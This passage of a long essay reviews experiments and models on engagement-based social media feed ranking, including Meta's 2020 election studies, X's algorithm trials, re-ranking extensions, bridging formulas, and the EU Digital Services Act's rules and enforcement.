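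It is also unclear how the diversified feed achieved this. Northwestern University says it demoted people who post very heavily, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight says it made no decisions about content and only demoted the accounts that engagement rankers usually over-amplify. The difference matters because demoting a few dominant accounts would not depend on a classifier like the one that failed in Facebook's at-risk countries.

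### From seeing posts to acting on them

Participants on the engagement feed saw more outrage, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from the other participants'. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts. Brady attributes this to a small minority who write and promote most of the extreme material, which engagement rankers then show to everyone else. A ranker can therefore change what millions of people see without leading most of them to write or promote such material themselves.

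*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* gives some reason to expect engagement ranking to change behavior. In four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated social network, engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favored the user's own side. Participants overestimated how common such posts were, and this was linked to a stronger intention to write some themselves. The Bluesky experiment's null result should count for more, because it recorded what people did on a real network over two months, not what they intended to do on a simulated one.

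Even that result provides little evidence about violence. Suppose engagement ranking led one user in a thousand to join a riot. On a platform with millions of users in one country, that would be a catastrophe, with thousands of people rioting. In an experiment that divides 2,000 people among three feeds, it would on average affect fewer than one person per group, and average rates of posting and liking would barely change.

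The studies also average over many posts and many days, while a crisis may depend on one rumor spreading over a few hours, as in Southport. Timing seems to matter, because the engagement feed on Bluesky amplified outrage about twice as much after the election as before it. People had more to be angry about by then, and the ranker had more angry posts to promote. Amplification could be even greater during a riot, but results from a left-leaning network after an election are a poor guide to how much greater.

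## Experiments that turn ranking on or off

Engagement ranking changes which posts people see, but people can read an angry post without changing their minds. Researchers have tested whether ranking affects political views by randomly assigning users to feeds with and without it.

### Facebook's test in February 2018

A month after Facebook announced its switch to MSI, one of its researchers almost entirely shut off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. The internal report on the experiment was among the documents Haugen leaked. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the reporter Alex Kantrowitz's account of it.

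Most of the results favored ranking. Without it, engagement fell significantly and people hid 50% more posts. Posts from groups rose to the top of the feed. People also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. The researcher noted that Facebook normally demotes such posts heavily because users complain about their quality.

However, people spent more time scrolling to find something interesting and saw more ads, so Facebook made more money. Techdirt took this as evidence against the theory that Facebook ranks posts purely for profit, but conceded that annoyed users might eventually leave. The result also complicates the usual criticism of engagement ranking, because engagement is supposed to be a proxy for revenue and the two moved in opposite directions in this test.

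The test provides little evidence about a chronological feed of followed accounts, because so many posts came from pages that users had not chosen. Kantrowitz's account also doesn't cover users' political views.

### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

Meta and a group of American academics ran a much more thorough test from 24 September to 23 December 2020. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the academics chose the questions and had the final say over the text, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous. But according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), he also wrote that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the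 researchers' independence.

Meta recruited adults in the United States through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million people saw the invitation and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. Participants who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook's users, using traits such as predicted ideology and number of friends, but weighting cannot fully correct for differences between people who volunteer for a study and people who don't.

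In the experiment on feed algorithms, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some participants a chronological feed and left the others on the ranked one. The ranked group spent 73% more time on the platform than the average user, while the chronological group spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked group. The chronological group also liked, commented and reshared less, and shifted some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. But in the 2018 test, people without ranking had scrolled for longer. Perhaps users without ranking first search harder for good posts and later give up.

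The chronological feed also had different content. These are the changes on Facebook:

| Type of content | Average share of the feed | Change with chronological order |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 13.5% | +15% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +69% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% |
| Posts from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | −10% |
| Posts from sources on the other side | 20.7% | −10% |

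Chronological order made the content in Facebook feeds more civil but less reliable. This is probably because it removed both ranking by predicted engagement, which favors quarrels, and the ranking penalties Facebook applies to sources that repeatedly post falsehoods. On Instagram, chronological order did not reduce uncivil posts.

Guess and colleagues predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both disagreement over issues and affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. They also expected people to know less about the campaign and take less part in it. After three months, they found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

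A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, because reshares had carried more reliable reporting than unreliable reporting. Neither their polarization nor their support for political violence changed detectably. A third experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

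Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the results. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* quotes him as writing that there was "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the project, were more careful and said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months might be too short, the platforms might have been around for too long, or people might get too much information elsewhere.

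### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Facebook's "break the glass" measures changed the ranked feed during the experiment, so the control group did not have the ordinary ranker for the whole three months. Guess and colleagues had not reported this.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to estimate how much the temporary measures mattered. They used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links from more than a thousand outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalent to the table's 69% increase from ranked to chronological). Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary measures might account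 for a considerable part of this difference.

Their numbers allow a rough estimate. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed contained 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, the ordinary ranker would have shown about 78, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The measures would then account for a little under half of the difference between the two feeds.

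The true figure could be higher or lower. The measures covered only part of the experiment, which makes a smaller share more likely. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that false claims may have surged after the election, which would have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. And the timing doesn't fully match, because Facebook lifted many of the measures in December but the drop in views lasted until March.

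Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers agreed that readers should not apply their results to the algorithms Facebook used at other times. They said they had already included a similar caution in their paper, and they stood by its overall conclusions. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

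Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, published an editorial to alert readers to the problem but thought no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. That seems fair, because the experiment did measure the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running that autumn, though it would be a mistake to treat that feed as typical.

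The dispute is mostly about what people saw, and its implications for their attitudes are less clear. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the experiment might also have missed some harm that the ordinary ranker does to attitudes. It can't rule this out, and the letter from Bagchi and colleagues provides no evidence for it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Participants in the Meta project were already using ranked feeds, so it could test only the effect of turning ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning it off and on. In 2023 X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so the experiment did not need the company's help. It could test both changes because about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological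 feed.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to a chronological or a ranked feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks over the summer. The main sample has 4,965 people. Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those assigned to switch to the ranked feed with those assigned to stay. They made the reverse comparison among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

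| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

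All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The comparison that tested switching the algorithm off had three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a detectable effect. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If ranking had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large in about one experiment in 250.

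Neither switch changed which party people identified with, and neither changed affective polarization.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common on the ranked feed than on the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists whose posts it showed them. By the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

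If this explanation is right, someone who leaves the ranked feed keeps seeing posts from accounts the ranker introduced, so comparing the two feeds understates the ranker's effect. The same could be true of the Meta experiment, since all its participants started with their existing friends, groups and pages.

This explanation is plausible, and the experiment shows that exposure to the ranked feed changed whom people followed. But nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the lasting influence of those new accounts is inferred from people who started on the ranked feed and, when they left it, kept the accounts they already followed.

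Users who started on the chronological feed had also deliberately chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the other group. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits. They acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

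The account-following mechanism also doesn't rescue the claim that ranking raises affective polarization. If years of ranking had made people hostile and the hostility had simply persisted, switching the algorithm on for new people should have started to produce it. Seven weeks may be too short, but it was long enough to change people's views on Ukraine. (Feelings toward the other party can move even faster under a different kind of treatment, since Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered them in ten days by re-ranking hostile political posts.)

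A shift toward conservative opinions is not in itself a harm, and the experiment does not show that engagement ranking pushes people to the right in general. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the direction of the shift depends on the posts available to the ranker. The algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts, which happened to be conservative on X in 2023 but might not be on another platform or in another country. Like the audit of Twitter's feed, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the engagement objective from that of any intervention by the owner.

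Opinion also shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The ranker therefore seems to have persuaded people who were already receptive.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of only scattered individuals. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that critics of social media usually have a much larger change in mind. The effect of such a change may not be the sum of the effects on individuals.

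*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to an experiment on a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Either way, the two groups look alike, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

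In a social network, ranking also affects people on chronological feeds, through what friends with ranked feeds share and tell them. To avoid this, researchers would have to assign whole networks of friends and family to the same feed, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment on social media that has done this.

An experiment on readers is even less able to detect an effect on the people who write posts. Politicians and publishers write for their whole audience and have no reason to change their tone because a few thousand readers now have chronological feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Frimer and others, who measured a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed part of it to the positive feedback uncivil tweets received. This agrees with what Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers, though likes and reposts can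 reward incivility on a chronological feed too.

Extreme users are too few to affect an average, and they are also unlikely to take part. Someone preparing for violence would probably not agree to share data with Meta and fill in five surveys.

Some effects that matter politically are too small for even very large experiments to establish. In another experiment from the Meta project, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook appeared to shift voting away from Trump by 2.6%, enough to decide a close election, but the result did not meet the researchers' standard for significance.

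### Why the missing effects cannot be assumed

These are good reasons not to treat a null result as proof that ranking is harmless, but they aren't evidence that it is harmful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that even if deactivating Facebook had changed no votes, the site could still have influenced voters over many years. That is true, but such a result would be equally consistent with Facebook having had no influence. These experiments can't support a theory of harm that is compatible with every result they could produce.

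Network-wide effects could also run in the opposite direction. Chronological feeds showed participants more posts from untrustworthy sources. If everyone had such a feed, people would share some of those posts, and the increase might grow. Authors would also adapt, probably by posting more often, as Italy's fringe accounts did when Facebook demoted political posts.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues place more weight on studies of places where the internet or social media arrived at different times. These studies have fairly consistently linked social media to hate crime, polarization and lower trust. But like the German and Russian studies, they compare more access to a platform with less, so they don't isolate any effects of ranking that the feed experiments missed.

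Computer models can describe what a change made for all users might do, if their assumptions hold. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) builds such a model from retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model has separate parameters for which posts people see and how they respond. The researchers used it to simulate a chronological feed and measured segregation, meaning how sharply the outlets' and politicians' audiences divided into separate blocs.

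Segregation fell in every simulation when everyone had the chronological feed, and in 86% of simulations when only a random 10% of users had it. An experiment that surveys individuals about their attitudes would not detect this change.

The result depends heavily on how the model represents a chronological feed. Simulated users see posts only from accounts they retweeted in the previous month, and they view as many posts as before, although real users in the 2020 experiment spent less time on the platforms. The model also holds politicians' and outlets' posting fixed, so it leaves out any effect the feed has on how they post. Audiences that overlap more are not necessarily less hostile to each other.

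Better experiments could test several of these possibilities. A platform could assign new users to different feeds from their first day, before any ranker has influenced whom they follow. It could change the feed for whole towns, so that most of a participant's friends have the same one. To learn how authors respond, it would probably have to change the feed for a whole country or language community for months, because a smaller change wouldn't reach most of an author's readers. Outside researchers can't run these experiments without the platform's cooperation, and even Meta's project with academics never tried them.

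## Trials of other ranking objectives, and laws that bear on them

Although researchers outside a platform cannot change the feed of a whole town, they can change the feed in a volunteer's browser without asking the company. This lets them test objectives that no large platform offers, as they did with the "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

The method uses a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the feed and sends its posts to the researchers' server. The server scores the text of each post with a classifier and reorders the posts, and the extension displays them in the new order. X's engagement ranker still selects the posts first, so the researchers mostly rearrange its selection.

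Piccardi and colleagues used this method in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans, and *Science* published the results in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them as hostile. About a tenth of the posts in participants' ordinary feeds met that standard.

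The study lasted ten days, and the researchers changed nothing for the first three. They then ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, they pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure by 91%. In the other, they inserted about 11 flagged posts a day from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship had led the team to move posts instead of removing them. Nearly three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

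The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both margins of error almost reach zero, but the two results are more convincing together because opposite treatments shifted feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of rising polarization in the United States. This compares only the size of the shifts, since nobody checked whether they lasted. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they scrolled, but those effects had faded by the final survey.

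Meta's 2020 experiments found no such change, perhaps because they did not target hostile political content. A chronological feed changes almost everything at once, and few posts in the ranked Facebook feed were uncivil to begin with.

The X experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents. It is weaker evidence that ranking for engagement causes the hostile posts in feeds. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This would suggest that an engagement ranker adds hostility mainly by showing more political posts, but Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker selected angrier political posts without selecting more of them.

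How much engagement X would lose is also uncertain. An early version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people whose feeds showed less political hostility spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### Five rankers on three platforms

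*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial, in which 9,386 Americans used an extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The organizers tested five rankers, three chosen through a competition among researchers and two of their own. About 1,400 people used each ranker, and a control group of about 2,700 kept the platforms' usual order. Every feed, including the control group's, passed through the same server with the same delay, so slower loading cannot explain the results.

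| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, stereotypes, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042 (significant) |
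| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (significant) |

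The five rankers together reduced the index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines ratings of both parties with how comfortable people are having friends from each. The average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other was about 40 points, and it shrank by 1.5. (The change in the index is significant at the usual 5% level, but the change in the rating gap only at 10%.)

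Stray and colleagues consider the 1.5-point change similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found in their ten-day study on X. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, whereas about half of the 1.5-point change came from people feeling less warmth toward their own. The effect on feelings toward opponents is therefore probably smaller than in the ten-day study.

All five estimates are in the same direction, and the trial is too small to establish which ranker works best. Still, Uprank Bridging reduced polarization significantly only in the version that also demoted toxic posts. Add News reduced polarization without demoting anything, but its users did not become better informed about the news.

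### Time spent and users' experience

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. They conclude that platforms' current rankers are not necessarily the best even for business, and that a less polarizing feed need not lose users.

The pooled time figures may not represent all five rankers. They are almost identical to the figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankers, which started a month before the rest. A simple average of the five rankers' separate estimates gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X. Diverse Approval was an exception, cutting time on X by half a minute a day without significantly affecting time on the other two platforms. The general conclusion still holds for the two rankers that significantly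 reduced polarization, because neither significantly changed total time on the three platforms.

Users' reported experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index. The index covered whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen content that was bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of the decline. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary for general readers, suggests that news about the other side may just be depressing, and acknowledges that the team had hardly tested the rankers on users beforehand. A company could presumably fix some of this, as Facebook did when it weakened its "bad for the world" classifier, but would lose some of the benefit.

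The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker. The extension could not reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and the trial was too small to change what publishers write. But publishers might imitate whatever the classifiers score highly, for example by opening an attack with a personal story. Some members of the team are now building feeds of this kind for Bluesky, where anyone could choose to use them.

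### Support for partisan violence

The rankers had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence. The survey asked whether violence by one's own party was justified and whether it was ever acceptable for its members to send threats to the other side's leaders. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.020 standard deviations. The data are compatible with effects from a fall of about 0.015 to a rise of about 0.055, so a substantial average reduction is unlikely.

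The trial offers modest support for the common claim that ranking makes people hate their opponents, but no support for the further claim that this hatred leads to violence. Political scientists already disagreed about whether affective polarization leads to violence, and this result is another reason to doubt that a polarization score measures the danger of riots.

It has less bearing on cases such as Southport or Mandalay, where the question is whether a ranker delivered a particular rumor, within hours, to people who already hated its target. Someone can join a mob after such a rumor without agreeing in a survey that political violence is justified. Facebook tried to slow fast-moving posts by demoting deep reshares, but none of the five rankers tried to slow such posts. A ranker designed to reduce the risk of riots would probably need to account for how a post is spreading as well as how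 it is worded.

### How bridging-based ranking works

Two of the rankers in the trial have "bridging" in their names but score posts only on tone. Bridging-based ranking usually means favoring posts that win approval from people who normally disagree with each other. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) contrasts it with engagement ranking, under which a divisive post can rank highly because one side is enthusiastic about it.

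The ranker first needs to know which users tend to disagree, either from labels such as party or from their past votes. It then estimates how much each group approves of a post. Finally, it combines these estimates in a way that prevents one group's enthusiasm from making up for another's disapproval. The simplest rule gives each post the approval rate of the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, writes this as

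$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G} \, a(s, G)$$

where $a(s,G)$ is the share of group $G$ that approves of statement $s$.

In an invented town, 80 people belong to a majority and 20 to a minority, and everyone votes for or against each of three posts.

| Post | Majority in favor | Minority in favor | Total votes in favor | Lowest group approval | Vote-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the minority | 80% | 5% | 65 | 5% | −0.15 |
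| Appeal for flood volunteers | 60% | 55% | 59 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Minority's complaint about the police | 20% | 90% | 34 | 20% | 0.10 |

Ranking by votes in favor puts the attack first, while ranking by each item's lowest approval in any group puts the appeal first and the attack last.

The final column uses a simplified version of the model behind X's Community Notes, which needs no group labels. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains how it learns people's viewpoints from their votes alone. The model predicts user $u$'s vote on note $n$ as

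$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate notes. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's, and $i_n$ is the note's remaining approval after the model accounts for viewpoint. The system ranks notes by $i_n$.

Suppose that a vote in favor counts 1 and a vote against −1, that $\mu$ and $i_u$ are zero, and that $f_u$ is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The majority's average vote on the attack is 0.6 and the minority's is −0.9. Then $i_n + f_n = 0.6$ and $i_n - f_n = -0.9$, so $f_n = 0.75$ and $i_n = -0.15$. The model attributes the majority's enthusiasm to its viewpoint and gives the attack no credit for it. The relative size of the two groups makes no difference. (The real system has to estimate all these numbers together from far fewer votes per user.)

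### Where bridging can fail

Minorities can lose reach under these formulas. If only 2% of the majority supported the complaint about the police, ranking by lowest group approval would place it below the attack on the people complaining. The vote model would still rank the complaint higher, scoring it −0.08 against −0.15 for the attack. Under either formula, a post that matters a great deal to one group may rank below a bland one that nobody minds. An engagement ranker would at least show the complaint to the minority's own members.

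Which divide a ranker bridges matters even more. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's model gives each user a single viewpoint number, and X expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. A single number can capture the main political divide but miss others. In Myanmar in 2017, the army and the civilian government were political rivals, but both portrayed the Rohingya as a threat. A ranker that rewarded agreement between the two camps' supporters might have promoted anti-Rohingya posts as common ground. Bridging protects third parties only if their approval counts too, and few Rohingya would have been able to vote against those posts. Many of those at risk were not on Facebook at all.

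Agreement between opposing sides is also a proxy. It stands in for truth or public value, but both sides can be wrong. A true correction can fail because one side rejects it, or arrive too late, as many Community Notes did during the 2024 riots.

People can also game the scores. An organized group could vote like its opponents for a while and then approve its own side's notes, creating the appearance of agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation of such systems, lists X's defenses, which include detecting cliques of users who rate the same notes together and waiting for more votes before confirming a note's status.

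The trial by Stray and colleagues doesn't settle how well bridging works. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging, had the smallest effect on polarization, but it used a language model's predictions of how average members of each party would react, rather than real people's approval. The team had not systematically checked those predictions.

### Hiding toxic posts

Other researchers have used browser extensions to remove rude or hateful material. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) studied 742 people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A random half of them spent six weeks with the extension hiding any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

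Those users spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there, and they saw 6% fewer ads on Twitter. They made up for some of the lost time on other sites, mainly Reddit and other social media. Both platforms would therefore have lost money, which helps explain why a company might leave such posts up. The Twitter result is at odds with the rise in time on X that Stray and colleagues found, but their study moved posts instead of hiding them, and X's ranker had changed between the two studies.

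These users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If toxicity is contagious, hiding it for everyone would reduce it by more than this experiment could show. In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, seeing more outrage did not significantly change how people posted.

A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain the lost engagement. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. People also appeared to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, so a post can attract clicks even if it leaves the reader worse off.

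In a later trial, hiding toxic posts made people's mental health worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen material had no such effect, so gaps in the feed do not explain the result.

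The researchers think the users became lonelier. Hiding a friend's angry post also hides news of that friend, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear allegiance came from the user's own side. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather by topic.

This is one fairly small study with a surprising result, so it needs repeating. In the larger trial, the ranker that demoted toxic posts did not change well-being, perhaps because users could still find those posts by scrolling. Even if the result holds, it covers only effects on people who read the feed. Germany's law against online hate appears to have reduced attacks on refugees slightly, and a refugee who avoids an attack gains far more than a user loses by feeling somewhat lonelier.

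### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

No American or British law described so far prescribes how a platform must rank lawful posts, and Section 230 protects ranking from many lawsuits. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, doesn't prescribe a ranking objective either, but it gives a regulator grounds to challenge a platform's choice of objective.

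Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. It does not require them to publish the weights, so a company could comply by saying that it considers likes, replies and reports, without revealing that it gives one reply as much weight as 27 likes.

Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. This version can be chronological, but a list of a country's most popular posts would also qualify and would still reward engagement. The option protects only users who choose it, so it does little for people harmed by what others see.

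Articles 34 and 35 bear most directly on collective harm. The same large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including the effects of their recommenders. The Act lists illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and mental health among these risks. Companies must take reasonable measures to reduce these risks, which may include changing the ranking algorithm. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for violations.

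Article 40 lets approved researchers demand data for studying these risks. If a case like Southport occurred inside the EU, the data could include records of how the rumor reached its viewers, which are missing for Southport. But Article 40 does not let researchers make a company run an experiment on a whole town.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission has begun to challenge engagement-driven design, but so far mainly for its effects on users. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the features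 at issue included personalized recommendations as well as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

The finding that addressed ranking most directly came on 6 November 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission objected that TikTok recommends more of a kind of video the more a user interacts with it, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it. This challenges the use of engagement as evidence of what a vulnerable person should see next.

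None of these findings is final, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, counts the November finding as the fifth in the TikTok case and complains that the company has yet to face far-reaching consequences (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026).

The three findings concern compulsive use and mental health, not riots or attacks on minorities. The Act would allow a case about public security, but it would be harder to prove. Investigators can show that a feed draws a teenager toward videos about sadness by following what one account receives. To show that a ranker contributed to a riot, they would need to trace a post through thousands of feeds and estimate what their users would have seen and done under another objective.

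## What exactly was misspecified

A regulator that wants a company to change its ranking objective has to explain what is wrong with the current one. Engagement may be a poor measure of what users value. The objective may leave out people who are harmed without using the app. The ranker may change the users whose reactions it predicts. Or the objective may have served the company's goal of earning revenue and been wrong only for everyone else. A feed can have several of these faults, but they need different fixes, and some of those fixes would not have helped the Rohingya or the mosque in Southport.

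### Engagement as a measure of what users value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who goes only by how fast the chips disappear will refill the bowl in both cases. A platform that assumes users want whatever they click on makes the same mistake, even if its only goal is to make users happy.

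Their model divides each user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. The user sees items one at a time. With probability $p$, an item appeals to impulse and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective part chooses whether to stay. It gets an average value of $v$ from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected net benefit of a visit, $S$, and the expected number of items viewed, $T$, are

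$$S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the items viewed after the user loses interest. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$.

With invented values of $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give these results:

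| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more compulsive again | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two very different changes raise viewing from five items to nine, and a test that records only visit length cannot distinguish them. If the company keeps making the feed more compulsive, viewing rises until the user suddenly quits. Engagement peaks just before then, when the user's benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider feeds in which more compulsive posts are also more enjoyable, where engagement and benefit rise together at first and later diverge.

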